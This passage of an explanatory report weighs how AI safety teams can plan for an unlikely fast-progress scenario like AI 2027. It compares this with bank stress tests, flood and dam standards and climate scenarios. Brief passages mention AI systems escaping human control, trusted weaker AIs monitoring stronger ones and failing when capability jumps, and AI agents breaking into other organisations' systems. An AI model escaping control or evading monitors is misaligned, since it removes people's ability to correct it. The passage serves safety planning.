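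Assuming too high a starting point is an error in the scenario, but it has a different effect from assuming too fast a growth rate. If the part of uplift above 1 doubles every five months but starts at half the level the scenario assumes, it will reach every later level exactly five months late. After ten months, uplift will be at the level the scenario predicted for month five, so the pace ratio will be 50%. Someone using that ratio would expect a milestone the scenario places at month 20 to arrive at month 40, but it would arrive at month 25.

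Some of AI 2027's other errors matter for safety plans even though they don't affect the pace of progress. AI 2027 puts its leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, whereas the AI Futures Project estimated that the top American companies were actually 0 to 2 months apart. A company with a nine-month lead could pause for six months to fix a safety problem and still be ahead. The leading company in the scenario also has good enough security by mid-2026 to withstand professional criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, but the Project doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI had met that standard by August.

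### From a pace ratio to a date

To turn a pace ratio into a new date, the AI Futures Project counts from April 2025, or 2025.25 as a decimal. AI 2027 has coding fully automated at the start of 2027, which is 1.75 years later. At a pace of r, the new date is

2025.25 + 1.75 / r

At 75% of the scenario's pace, automated coding would arrive at 2027.58, or about the beginning of August 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence follows about a year after automated coding, so the calculation for that milestone uses 2.75 years instead of 1.75.

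| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

At 84%, the median of the individual predictions, coding would be automated around May 2027, seven months earlier than at 65%. The choice of averaging method alone can therefore move the date by more than half a year.

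The AI Futures Project didn't think the ratio would stay constant, because it expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years. After using its model to account for this slowdown, it moved the period between automated coding and superintelligence from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030. Kokotajlo also gave the ratio little weight in August. He moved his model's date for automated coding one month earlier to reflect the 75% pace.

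### When progress speeds itself up

The formula gives the right answer if real progress is slower than the scenario's by the same proportion at every stage. That could be true even if progress accelerates, as long as it accelerates in the same way as in the scenario. Early results can't establish whether it will, because the acceleration hasn't happened yet.

Suppose a scenario has three stages that take 12, 6 and 3 months, because AI helps more with research at each stage. The scenario ends after 21 months. If the first stage actually takes 16 months, progress is at 75% of the scenario's pace, and dividing 21 months by 0.75 puts the end at month 28. But the same 75% pace can lead to different end dates, depending on why the first stage was slow. If the only reason was that a data centre opened late, the later stages may still take 6 and 3 months, and the end comes at month 25. If the reason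 was that AI helps less than the scenario assumed, the later stages may take 12 and 9 months, and the end comes at month 37.

In AI 2027, Lifland told AXRP, AI speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, and the explosive part follows in 2027. A reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the scenario is really two stories, one in which things carry on much as usual until early 2027 and one in which everything changes at once, and that getting the first right doesn't make the second likely. The newsletter had claimed that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something messier would predict the same things until very strong AI arrives. Lifland disagreed, and the newsletter softened the claim to say that their predictions don't differ much. Lifland expects useful evidence before very strong AI arrives but thinks it will take care to interpret.

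The 2024 survey suggests how hard it will be to check a fast scenario against progress so far. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Some people with long timelines expect the same benchmark scores as people with short timelines, but think the scores mean less. A year of good scores won't change their minds, and it isn't clear that it should.

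### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon seems well suited to telling a fast path from a slower one. Its long-run doubling time of about seven months and the four months of some more recent estimates give the following growth:

| Time since the start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 2.4 |
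| 24 months | 10.8-fold | 64-fold | 5.9 |

The error in a single model's measurement can easily be as large as the gap between the two paths after a year. Suppose METR measures a time horizon of 4 hours for one model and 11 hours for its successor six months later. The horizon appears to double every four months, but if the second model's true horizon is only 7 hours, the doubling time is more than seven months. To tell which path it is on, a team therefore needs several models and preferably two years of data, but it has only two years in total in the fast case.

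The horizon also depends on which tasks the testers choose and how reliable the model must be. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 models will have a 50% time horizon of years or decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts a horizon more like hours or days. Someone could therefore argue that the fast scenario has arrived by citing the 50% figure, or that it is far off by citing the 90% figure.

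The tests are also running out of long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The AI Futures Project calculated the horizon needed at the end of 2026 for AI 2027 to be on schedule. Its old model gives about three working weeks (120 hours) at 80% reliability, and its newer model gives about a year. Both are far beyond what METR can measure, so METR could use its tests to show that AI had fallen well behind the scenario, but not that it had kept up.

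Forecasters can find out quickly that they were too cautious. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster recounts that a mid-January prediction of the 50% time horizon for the whole year already looked clearly too low in early March.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch's Capabilities Index doesn't depend on one set of tasks, so it can still be used to track progress after individual tests become too easy. It has also been steadier. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 or 15 points a year since 2024.

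A single release is still a poor guide to the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project put the index at 161 in August, and a few weeks later Astra scored six points higher, a gain that would usually take nearly five months. Such jumps matter much less when growth is measured over the thirteen months from GPT-5 to Astra.

In the Project's model, every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to the index. A straight line on the index therefore means effective compute is growing exponentially, and an intelligence explosion would make the line bend upwards. The line had hardly bent by September 2026. This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that AI had already greatly accelerated progress across the industry. Help from AI could have made up for slower growth in something else, such as the size of training runs, and companies use models internally before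 the public scores appear.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

A direct measurement of uplift would be the best evidence on the fast scenario, but the available estimates differ widely, partly because some cover only coding and others cover more of the research process. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast some months later.

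Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In surveys that the AI Futures Project cites, the median coding uplift was 1.25 with a model from September 2025, and the average was 4 with Mythos Preview the following spring. The part above 1 grew twelvefold in about seven months, doubling roughly every two months. The Project thinks Mythos Preview was ahead of the usual trend, so it lengthens the doubling time to three and a half months. The first survey selected heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, so the two groups may not be comparable.

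Experiments have found much less uplift. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source programmers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR considers those figures too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Employees of AI companies, on the other hand, may overestimate the uplift. Kokotajlo argues that a constant bias wouldn't affect the growth rate much, which is right if people exaggerate by the same factor each time. But enthusiasm for a new model could easily make them exaggerate more.

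The AI Futures Project's simple forecast for automated coding uses only the present uplift, its doubling time and the uplift at which a company could do without programmers. Kokotajlo's estimates are 2, five months and 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. These are the results for other values, keeping his threshold of 20:

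| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | March 2029 | April 2030 |
| 2, his median | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4, the staff survey | May 2027 | September 2027 |

If growth continues at this rate, even the lowest measurement implies a date within four years. The doubts are therefore mostly about whether growth will continue at that rate and whether the threshold makes sense.

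One reader of the August update questioned the threshold, because even a large speedup for human programmers doesn't show that AI can work without them. If AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the remaining 5%, the uplift is 20, but a company that fired those people might finish nothing. In its full model, the Project avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That seems plausible in the long run, but the past growth of uplift is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do the last few tasks.

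Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. But he guessed the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had made the forecasts. The Project also admits that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although most of them tried not to look at the results first.

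The most recent evidence is the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. It may not measure quite the same thing as AI 2027's figure, but it is close to the scenario's 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. The measure that scored 17% in February may therefore have almost caught up with the scenario by November. But if the speed-up was 1.3-fold, the bottom of METR's range, the measure would still be well behind.

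Because the safety team works at an AI company, it can collect its own data instead of depending on outside estimates. It could compare how long similar research projects took before and after each new model, or give some projects access to the model a month later than others. The team would learn more about its two-year case from either method than from another average of fifteen predictions.

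## What low-probability scenarios are used for in other planning

Bank supervisors, emergency planners, dam engineers and flood authorities have planned for unlikely events for decades, but they disagree about whether to assign probabilities to them. British emergency planners give each scenario a probability range, the US Federal Reserve gives none, and American dam engineers are debating whether to start using them. Some of these groups' scenarios failed, often because planners had prepared for the wrong kind of disaster, and those failures are part of what makes their experience useful to the safety team.

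### Bank stress tests

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, calculates how much the largest banks would lose in an imaginary recession. Congress required these tests after the 2007–09 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) contains two scenarios running from early 2026 to early 2029. The baseline is close to the average of professional forecasts, and the other, called "severely adverse", is far worse:

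| | Baseline | Severely adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Peaks at 4.6% | Peaks at 10% |
| Share prices | Rise by 4–5% a year | Fall by 58% in nine months |
| House prices | Rise gradually | Fall by 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Rise by 4–5% a year | Fall by 39% |

The Federal Reserve's staff start the scenario with unemployment. Under the rule quoted in the Fed's *Review of Comments*, unemployment rises by 3 to 5 percentage points or to 10%, whichever is higher. Unemployment was 4.5% in 2025, so even a 5-point rise would reach only 9.5%, and the scenario uses 10%. If unemployment were already 8%, the peak would be 11% to 13%. The 10% floor makes the shock larger in good times, when banks are most tempted to take risks. House prices follow a similar rule, and the staff use a model of the economy to find values for output, incomes and inflation that fit the rise in unemployment.

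The rules specify how severe the recession must be, but not how likely. US unemployment has reached 10% three times since the Second World War, in 1982, 2009 and 2020, or about once every 27 years. A recession that combined 10% unemployment with all the other falls in the scenario would be rarer. One commenter called the 2026 scenario overly severe and implausible. The Federal Reserve replied that its variables resemble those of post-war recessions, and that a test may include things that have never happened. Both could be right, because nobody has said how rare the recession is supposed to be. Economic output falls by 7.8% in the 2025 scenario and by 4.6% in the 2026 scenario (Federal Reserve, 2026), although unemployment peaks at 10% in both. A new economic model probably explains much of the difference.

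The argument matters to banks because the result helps set how much capital they must hold. Capital here means shareholders' money, measured as a percentage of the bank's assets after weighting them for risk. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the calculation:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest capital ratio in the scenario + four quarters of planned dividends

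A bank whose capital ratio falls from 12% to 9.5% and that plans dividends worth 0.5% therefore needs a buffer of 3% on top of the ordinary minimum. In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks in that year's test would lose more than $708 billion on loans. This would lower their combined capital ratio by 1.6 percentage points, but all would stay above the minimum. The Federal Reserve had already decided to leave capital requirements unchanged until 2027, when it will run the test with revised models.

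Banks may fail in a real crisis if the scenario is too mild, but if it is too harsh, they hold capital that could have supported more lending. Six trade groups argued that the scenario should cover risks that firms "may plausibly face" because it translates directly into binding requirements (*Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*). In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on the scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Governor Michael Barr dissented, warning that the test would lose credibility and no longer measure the largest banks' capital needs effectively (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar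 transparência e responsabilidade*). In December the banking groups dropped a lawsuit against the tests (Hill 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). People who pay for protection have a reason to argue for a milder scenario, and doing so is easier when no one has stated how probable the scenario is.

A severe scenario can also be built around the wrong cause. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The bank wasn't yet subject to the Federal Reserve's stress test, but the test would have helped little, because interest rates fell in the severely adverse scenarios of the time, as they do in the 2026 scenario. The new rules add a little variety by testing banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks each year and counting the more damaging one.

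### The reasonable worst case in the UK's risk register

The British government's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of emergencies that could seriously harm the country. For each risk, officials and outside experts write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that they consider plausible enough to plan for. In the 2023 edition's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, which is about 840,000 deaths.

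The officials then place the scenario in one of five probability bands, the lowest below 0.2% and the highest above 25%. For accidents and natural hazards, the bands refer to the next five years. The pandemic scenario was in the 5–25% band. Although that range is wide, any scenario in it is at least 25 times as likely as one in the lowest band. An emergency planner who thinks the band is wrong can challenge it without disputing the number of deaths.

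Hospitals, emergency services and local authorities use low-probability scenarios to decide how much capacity they need, such as stocks of medicine or space in mortuaries. They can run out if the scenario is too mild, or spend money on supplies that expire unused if it is too severe.

Covid-19 exposed a different weakness. The 2017 register listed a flu pandemic with up to 750,000 deaths and, separately, an outbreak of a new infectious disease with about 100 deaths. Covid-19 was a new disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The flu scenario was severe enough, but its planners had assumed that nobody could stop a flu pandemic from spreading, so they had prepared to treat the sick and bury the dead and had few plans for mass testing or lockdowns. In 2024 the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic recommended that the government stop relying on a single reasonable worst case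 for each risk, consider a wider range of scenarios, and plan to prevent emergencies as well as cope with them.

### The probable maximum flood

US regulators have long required many dams above populated areas to withstand the "probable maximum flood", roughly the largest flood that could reasonably happen there. Engineers first estimate the most rain that could physically fall over the area by taking the heaviest storms on record in the region and scaling them up to the moistest air that could occur there. For example, if a storm dropped 400 mm of rain from air holding 50 mm of water, and the air could hold 70 mm, they would increase the rainfall to 560 mm. They then place the enlarged storm over the dam's catchment, assume wet ground and perhaps melting snow, and calculate how much water would reach the dam.

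The flood estimate determines how high the dam must be and how much water its spillway must carry. If the estimate is too low, water can flow over the top and wash the dam away. An estimate that is too high makes the owner pay for a larger spillway than the dam needs.

Despite its name, the probable maximum flood can be exceeded. The estimate depends on measured storms, mostly from about a century of records, and a bigger storm is always possible. Traditionally the flood has no stated probability, but Australian guidelines do assign probabilities to the underlying rainfall. These range from about 1 in 10,000 a year for very large catchments to 1 in 10 million for small ones, with very wide uncertainty. Two dams that meet the same "maximum" standard may therefore face very different risks.

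In 2024 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine proposed redefining maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded during a stated climate period. Engineers would then have to choose that probability openly and update the estimate as the climate changes. The committee also wanted them to move over time from scaling up old storms to simulating new ones with detailed climate models.

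Guidelines from the US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many large dams in the western states, call for action when a dam's chance of failing is above about 1 in 10,000 a year, or roughly 1% over a century. Estimating these probabilities also lets the bureau compare repairs. If the same number of people live below two dams, fixing a leak that cuts one dam's annual risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 does a hundred times as much good as building a larger spillway that cuts the other's from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

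Stated probabilities can give false confidence, though. Chinese engineers designed the Banqiao Dam for a flood they expected once in a thousand years. In August 1975 a typhoon brought far more rain than they had allowed for, and the collapse of Banqiao and other nearby dams killed tens of thousands of people. A thousand-year flood estimated from a few decades of records is largely a guess about the shape of the distribution. The proposed US definition has the same difficulty, but it at least lets other engineers check the guess.

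### High-end sea-level rise and the Thames

In 2009 the UK's official climate projections included a range called H++, of 0.93 to 1.9 metres of sea-level rise around the UK by 2100. It was meant to help planners test what they would do if the ordinary projections turned out too low. The scientists gave it no probability but described the top of the range as very unlikely this century. They based the top on evidence of how fast seas rose during the last warm period between ice ages, when the climate resembled today's in some ways.

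The Environment Agency used a high-end scenario of this kind for the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which covers flood defences for London and the estuary. At first the worst case was a 4.2-metre rise in extreme water levels, combining sea-level rise with stronger storm surges. Further research reduced it to 2.7 metres. The Agency based its near-term works on a rise of about 90 cm by 2100, but worked out how to adapt the defences if the water rose towards 2.7 metres.

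The Agency did this by dividing the plan into decisions with dates. It monitors sea level and other indicators, reviews the plan regularly, and can bring later decisions forward if the sea rises faster than expected. In its 2023 update, it moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also said that the country must choose a long-term replacement or upgrade for the barrier by 2040 so that it is working by 2070.

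The high-end scenario therefore affects what the Agency leaves room to build later more than what it builds now. For example, a hypothetical town could build a 2-metre sea wall today for £100 million, or a 1-metre wall for £60 million with foundations wide enough to raise it later for another £50 million. If there is a 10% chance that the town will need the extra height, the flexible wall costs £65 million on average. The tall wall is cheaper on average only if that chance is above 80%. This ignores interest, which would favour waiting even more.

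The flexible wall is safe only if the town gets enough warning. If raising the wall takes ten years and the town learns only five years ahead that it must do so, the cheaper design will leave it with too low a wall for five years. Sea level usually rises slowly enough for such a plan to work, but rapid ice loss from Antarctica could leave much less time.

### What RCP8.5 is still useful for

Climate researchers have a different reason for defending RCP8.5, which is that they often want to know how the climate system behaves, and strong forcing makes its response easier to distinguish from natural variation. Sarofim and colleagues note that temperatures naturally vary by about 0.2°C from year to year, about as much as the climate has recently warmed in a decade.

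Suppose a region's rainfall increases by 2% for each degree of warming but varies randomly by 4% between simulations. After 1.5°C of warming, the increase is 3%, which natural variation easily hides. After 4°C, it is 8%, twice the variation. Averaging many runs of the 1.5°C scenario could give the same clarity, but it would take about seven times as many runs, because the random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Simulating 4°C therefore saves computing time, but it can mislead if rainfall doesn't respond in proportion to warming.

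Economists need simulations of high warming to build damage functions, the formulas that relate warming to losses such as poorer harvests or extra deaths. If the simulations stop at 3°C, economists have to extrapolate to estimate losses at 4°C. In the ensemble that Sarofim and colleagues built, the median warming in 2100 is 2.8°C but the 95th percentile is 4.2°C, so a useful formula has to cover temperatures well above the median.

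Third, because most climate simulations end in 2100, researchers can use a hot simulation of that year to study the climate of 2150. Sarofim and colleagues treat a 1% chance as enough for a scenario to matter to general climate policy. By that standard, forcing above 8.5 watts per square metre is too unlikely for 2100, at 0.5%, but clearly relevant for 2150, at about 7%. They acknowledge that others could choose a different threshold. People demand that the risk from nuclear plants be far below 1%, and few carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is below 10%.

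The new climate scenarios meet much of this need in another way. Van Vuuren, one of their designers, told E&E News that the new highest scenario reaches the old one's emissions outcomes about fifty years later. It leads to roughly 5°C of warming by 2150 instead of 2100. Researchers who run their models to 2150 no longer need a separate scenario to stand in for that year.

RCP8.5 can also stand in for feedbacks that models leave out, such as thawing permafrost. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, compares planning for worst cases to buying insurance. The comparison supports studying high-end warming, but unrealistic emissions are a poor substitute for the missing feedbacks because nobody can tell whether they add too much warming or too little. A better method is to estimate the feedbacks separately and include them when calculating the probability of high-end warming.

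### Studying impacts by warming level

Critics can object that none of this requires RCP8.5 itself, because researchers can study impacts by warming level without assuming a particular date or emissions pathway. To study 3°C, they pick out the years in each simulation when the world is about 3°C warmer and look at the floods, droughts and heatwaves in those years. They then use a simpler model to estimate when the world might reach 3°C and how likely that is. A medium scenario is enough for this if its simulations get that warm.

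Sarofim and colleagues accept this method and use it to defend the high-end scenario, since researchers still need simulations that reach the highest temperatures of interest. A single high-emissions run passes through 2°C, 3°C and 4°C, so they recommend the high-end scenario to researchers who can use only one. Its low probability does little harm because they don't need its dates to be right.

The method works less well for impacts that depend on how fast the world warms. Glaciers and oceans respond slowly to warming, so sea level will have risen less when the world reaches 3°C if that happens in 2060 than if it happens in 2120. Sarofim and colleagues also make an exception for scenarios in which temperatures rise and then fall.

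So the objection is right about RCP8.5's account of coal use and dates, but it isn't a reason to stop running hot simulations. It is also a reason not to base construction directly on the scenario. Sarofim and colleagues warn that planners who rely on pessimistic projections may build sea walls higher than is worthwhile or abandon property unnecessarily. For such decisions, they suggest that a scenario of 6 watts per square metre, which has a 25% chance of being exceeded in 2100, might be more suitable than one of 8.5.

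An AI safety team could plan by capability level in the same way. It could list the safeguards a company needs before its AI systems can do most of its research, without predicting whether that will happen in 2027 or 2035. But the team would eventually have to estimate how quickly one level will follow another. If two levels are three months apart, and a safeguard needed by the second takes a year to build, work on it has to start before the first level is reached.

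### When planning for an unlikely case works

Using an unlikely scenario well seems to depend on a few conditions, and each of these practices has had trouble when one was missing. One condition is that people know the scenario is unlikely. The Federal Reserve (2026) states that its scenarios "are not forecasts", but the label "business as usual" concealed how unlikely RCP8.5 was. The word "maximum" misleads dam owners in the other direction, because it hides the chance of something worse.

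The failure also has to cost much more than the protection and be hard to undo. A dam owner can't wait for a collapse and then enlarge the spillway. If a failure is cheap to repair, as with a flooded car park, it is better to accept one occasionally. So planning for a high-end sea level could be right for a nuclear power station but wasteful for a footpath.

Protection has to be affordable even if the event never comes. The Thames plan does this by postponing the largest costs until there is more evidence. For banks, the dispute is mainly about the cost of extra capital, and the Federal Reserve's decision to seek public comment every year gives them regular chances to contest it.

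Finally, somebody has to be responsible for revising the scenario, as the Environment Agency is for the Thames. But in 1999 the National Weather Service stopped updating the maximum precipitation reports that American dam engineers rely on, and many regulators went on using reports that were decades old. Climate scenarios have an official committee, but it works in rounds of about seven years. According to E&E News, the committee dropped the 8.5 scenario because it had become too extreme to be useful to policymakers, and some researchers were still surprised that the replacement was so much lower.

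### How AI safety compares

The strongest reason to prepare for fast AI progress is that failure could be permanent. If AI systems escaped human control and couldn't be stopped, as in one ending of AI 2027, nobody could repair the damage and try again. People could recover from many other AI failures, so this argument doesn't justify planning every safeguard around the fast case.

AI 2027 calls its scenario one of many possible futures, but readers still treated the year in the title as a prediction. A company's safety team can be clearer by writing its own estimate of the likelihood next to the scenario and saying which decisions the scenario is for.

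Some protective measures are more affordable than others. The team of twenty could prepare tests and security early at little extra cost, because the company will eventually need them. Giving up a five-year research project would be a bigger loss than preparing early if progress turned out slow. A long pause in development could be very expensive for a company whose rivals are at most two months behind, and its managers would have the same reason as the banks to argue that the fast case is implausible.

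The UK's 2023 risk register treated AI as a long-term, chronic risk and gave it no reasonable worst-case scenario of its own. The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts every few months, but no company has to change its plans when the forecasts change. A company could partly address this by naming someone who must review the fast scenario after each new model and can reopen the plan.

Other planners would not consider the team's fast case especially unlikely. Converting the different periods into rough yearly rates makes them easier to compare:

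| Event | Chance | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team's fast case | 10% within two years | 5% |
| The pandemic in the UK's 2023 register | 5–25% within five years | 1–6% |
| US unemployment of 10% | Three times in about 80 years | 4% |
| Failure of a dam at the Bureau of Reclamation's limit | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.01% |

But the first figure has much less evidence behind it than the others. Economists have data on about a dozen post-war recessions, and epidemiologists have the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020. Even the dam figure is based on records of rainfall, earthquakes and past dam failures. AI has never taken over most of a company's research, so forecasters have no past frequency from which to estimate the chance. They can extend trends or ask experts, but two well-informed people can still arrive at 2% and 40% because they have no shared record to check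 their estimates against.

A record of past events also shows which protections work. Engineers have learned from dams that failed, and the UK rewrote its pandemic plans after Covid-19. A safety team can learn from smaller incidents, such as AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, but these may reveal little about systems that do most of the research themselves. Covid-19 suggests that the team should test its safeguards against several kinds of fast progress. A plan built only around the secretive leading company in AI 2027 could fail if several companies reached the same level together, or if the first serious harm came from people misusing AI.

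A dam owner can't change how much it rains, but the team's own company also affects how likely the fast case is. An AI company makes that case more likely if it uses its models to speed up research, and less likely if it slows down.

The Thames planners also lacked data, because nobody has measured a modern collapse of a large ice sheet. But they could use the physics of ice and evidence from the last warm period to judge how fast the sea might rise. AI researchers have no comparable period to study and no agreed physical limit on the speed of progress, so the safety team can't tell whether its two-year case is close to the fastest possible or much slower.

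## How much weight an unlikely fast scenario deserves in AI safety

The safety team of twenty can't decide how much effort to give its fast case from the one in ten estimate alone. It also has to estimate how much good its work would do if that case came true, compared with what the same people could do for a slower one. This second estimate is harder to make, and the published attempts reach different conclusions about whether it favours fast scenarios.

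### Probability times leverage

The expected value of an extra hour of work on a scenario is the scenario's probability multiplied by its leverage, which is the good the hour does if the scenario happens. Suppose a fast scenario has a 10% chance of happening and an hour of work on it would prevent 6 units of harm, while a slower scenario has a 50% chance and an hour would prevent 1 unit. The expected benefits are 0.6 and 0.5 units, so the hour is slightly better spent on the fast scenario, even though it is only a fifth as likely.

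Most measures have effects in more than one scenario, and the planner has to add these up. A drastic measure might do 5 units of good in the fast case but 1 unit of harm in every other case, perhaps because the team loses its colleagues' trust. With a 10% chance of the fast case, the expected result is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, a net harm. In the discussion of *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline*, one participant was extremely worried about such gambles, which look good only to people who are overconfident about early dates. The author, who expects AI fairly soon, agreed that the point was very important for the field as a whole and wanted funders to hedge.

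### Why fast worlds might have more leverage

The usual argument for giving weight to the fast scenario is that it is neglected. If AI automates its own research in 2027, nearly everyone who will ever help prepare for it is already working on the problem. If that happens in 2045, two more decades of researchers, officials and donors will have contributed, and one person's work today will be a much smaller part of the total.

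Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that people can prepare better for the near future because they have a clearer idea of what it will look like. It is also easier to switch from short-term preparation to a long project than the reverse. Someone who prepared for 2027 can start a ten-year project in 2028 if fast AI hasn't arrived, but someone two years into a ten-year project when it arrives can't go back and prepare for it. Delaney notes an exception for work that takes many years however many people do it, such as building a community.

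The other main argument is that AI takeover is more likely in fast worlds. In their Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor explain that the most promising defences use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and help train stronger ones. These defences work less well if each system is far more capable than the last. Suppose, as an invented example, that the fast world has a 10% probability and a 50% risk of takeover, the medium world a 50% probability and a 10% risk, and the slow world a 40% probability and a 2% risk. The fast world then contributes 5 percentage points of the 10.8% total risk, almost half, even though it is the least likely of the three.

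But high risk doesn't always mean high leverage. Delaney also describes the opposite view, that someone who thinks disaster is very likely should concentrate on the worlds where success is still achievable. If a piece of work improves the odds of success by a tenth, a 50% chance of success rises by 2.4 percentage points, while a 1% chance rises by only 0.1. Work in a fast world therefore has the most leverage if that world is dangerous but not nearly hopeless.

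The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different problem in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that the more danger humanity faces, the less it gains from escaping any one danger, because another may soon follow. For example, if the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, people who survive this one can expect about 4 more centuries on average, compared with 99 if the risk is 1%. This weakens the case for planning for the fast world only if that world remains more dangerous than the others after people have avoided an AI takeover. MacAskill and Taylor both guess the opposite, that other catastrophes are slightly less likely if AI comes early.

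### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, quantified the argument about neglect. He compared "AI soon" (roughly human-level AI within twenty years) with "AI later" (in the five decades after that), and assumed that nobody knows how hard either safety problem is, even to within a factor of a hundred or so. Under that assumption, the chance of solving a problem rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The benefit of one more year of work is then proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work the problem will receive before people need the solution.

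The value of extra work on AI soon, relative to extra work on AI later, is the product of three ratios:

(probability of soon / probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon / its relevance to later) × (total work on later / total work on soon)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group where he worked. Multiplying their median answers gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. They thought AI was less than a quarter as likely to arrive soon as to arrive later, but by these estimates extra work on the early scenario was still about three times as valuable.

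This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes the opposite, that work attracts more work and effort on each problem grows exponentially. Someone who increases all the work done so far by 1% then keeps the total 1% higher for good, so the value of extra work depends on how much each problem has already received, rather than on when people need the solution. The researchers' median estimate was that AI later had received three times as much work as AI soon, so the result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. This makes extra work on AI later about one and a half times as valuable as extra work on AI soon.

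Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, and he leaned weakly towards doing more on AI soon. That conclusion depends on using the median answers. Multiplying the most extreme answers to each question gives a range of about 0.1 to 150 for the first model's result.

His numbers are also out of date. "Soon" meant before 2035, which now covers most of the dates AI forecasters debate, and the field was tiny in 2015. The reasoning holds up better, and people have applied it to other risks. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives the example that if climate change has very large effects within a decade, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback rather than the gradual build-up of industrial emissions. Preparing for an early disaster can therefore require different work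 from preparing for a late one, even for the same risk.

### MacAskill and Taylor's three dates

In January 2026, MacAskill and Taylor compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research, setting aside how likely each one is.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely a current front-runner in the US | Probably the US, with a substantial chance of China | The US or China, about equally likely |
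| Progress after automation | Very fast, mostly through better software | Probably slower | Slower than in either earlier case |
| The world at the time | Much like today's, with little AI use by governments and most industries | Has had a decade to get used to AI | Has used AI throughout the economy for years |
| The AI safety field | Fairly rich but unable to spend most of its money in time | Larger and better informed | Has had twenty more years to learn, but may have little influence if the leaders are in China |

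They then separated two ways of improving the long-term future. Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely:

takeover impact = cut in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power:

trajectory impact = rise in the value of that future × chance of avoiding a takeover

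The argument that fast worlds are neglected and dangerous covers only the reduction in takeover risk. MacAskill and Taylor's main addition is that this reduction is worth more if the future it protects is better. In a footnote to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of their note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, they set the value of a future after an AI takeover at 0 and that of the best achievable future at 1. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.002 if a future without a takeover is worth 0.2, and 0.003 if that future is worth 0.3.

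They estimate that the future without a takeover is worth 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it comes in 2045. In the 2027 case, they worry most that a few people will gain nearly all the power because events move too fast for institutions to respond. In the 2045 case, they worry most about the influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's.

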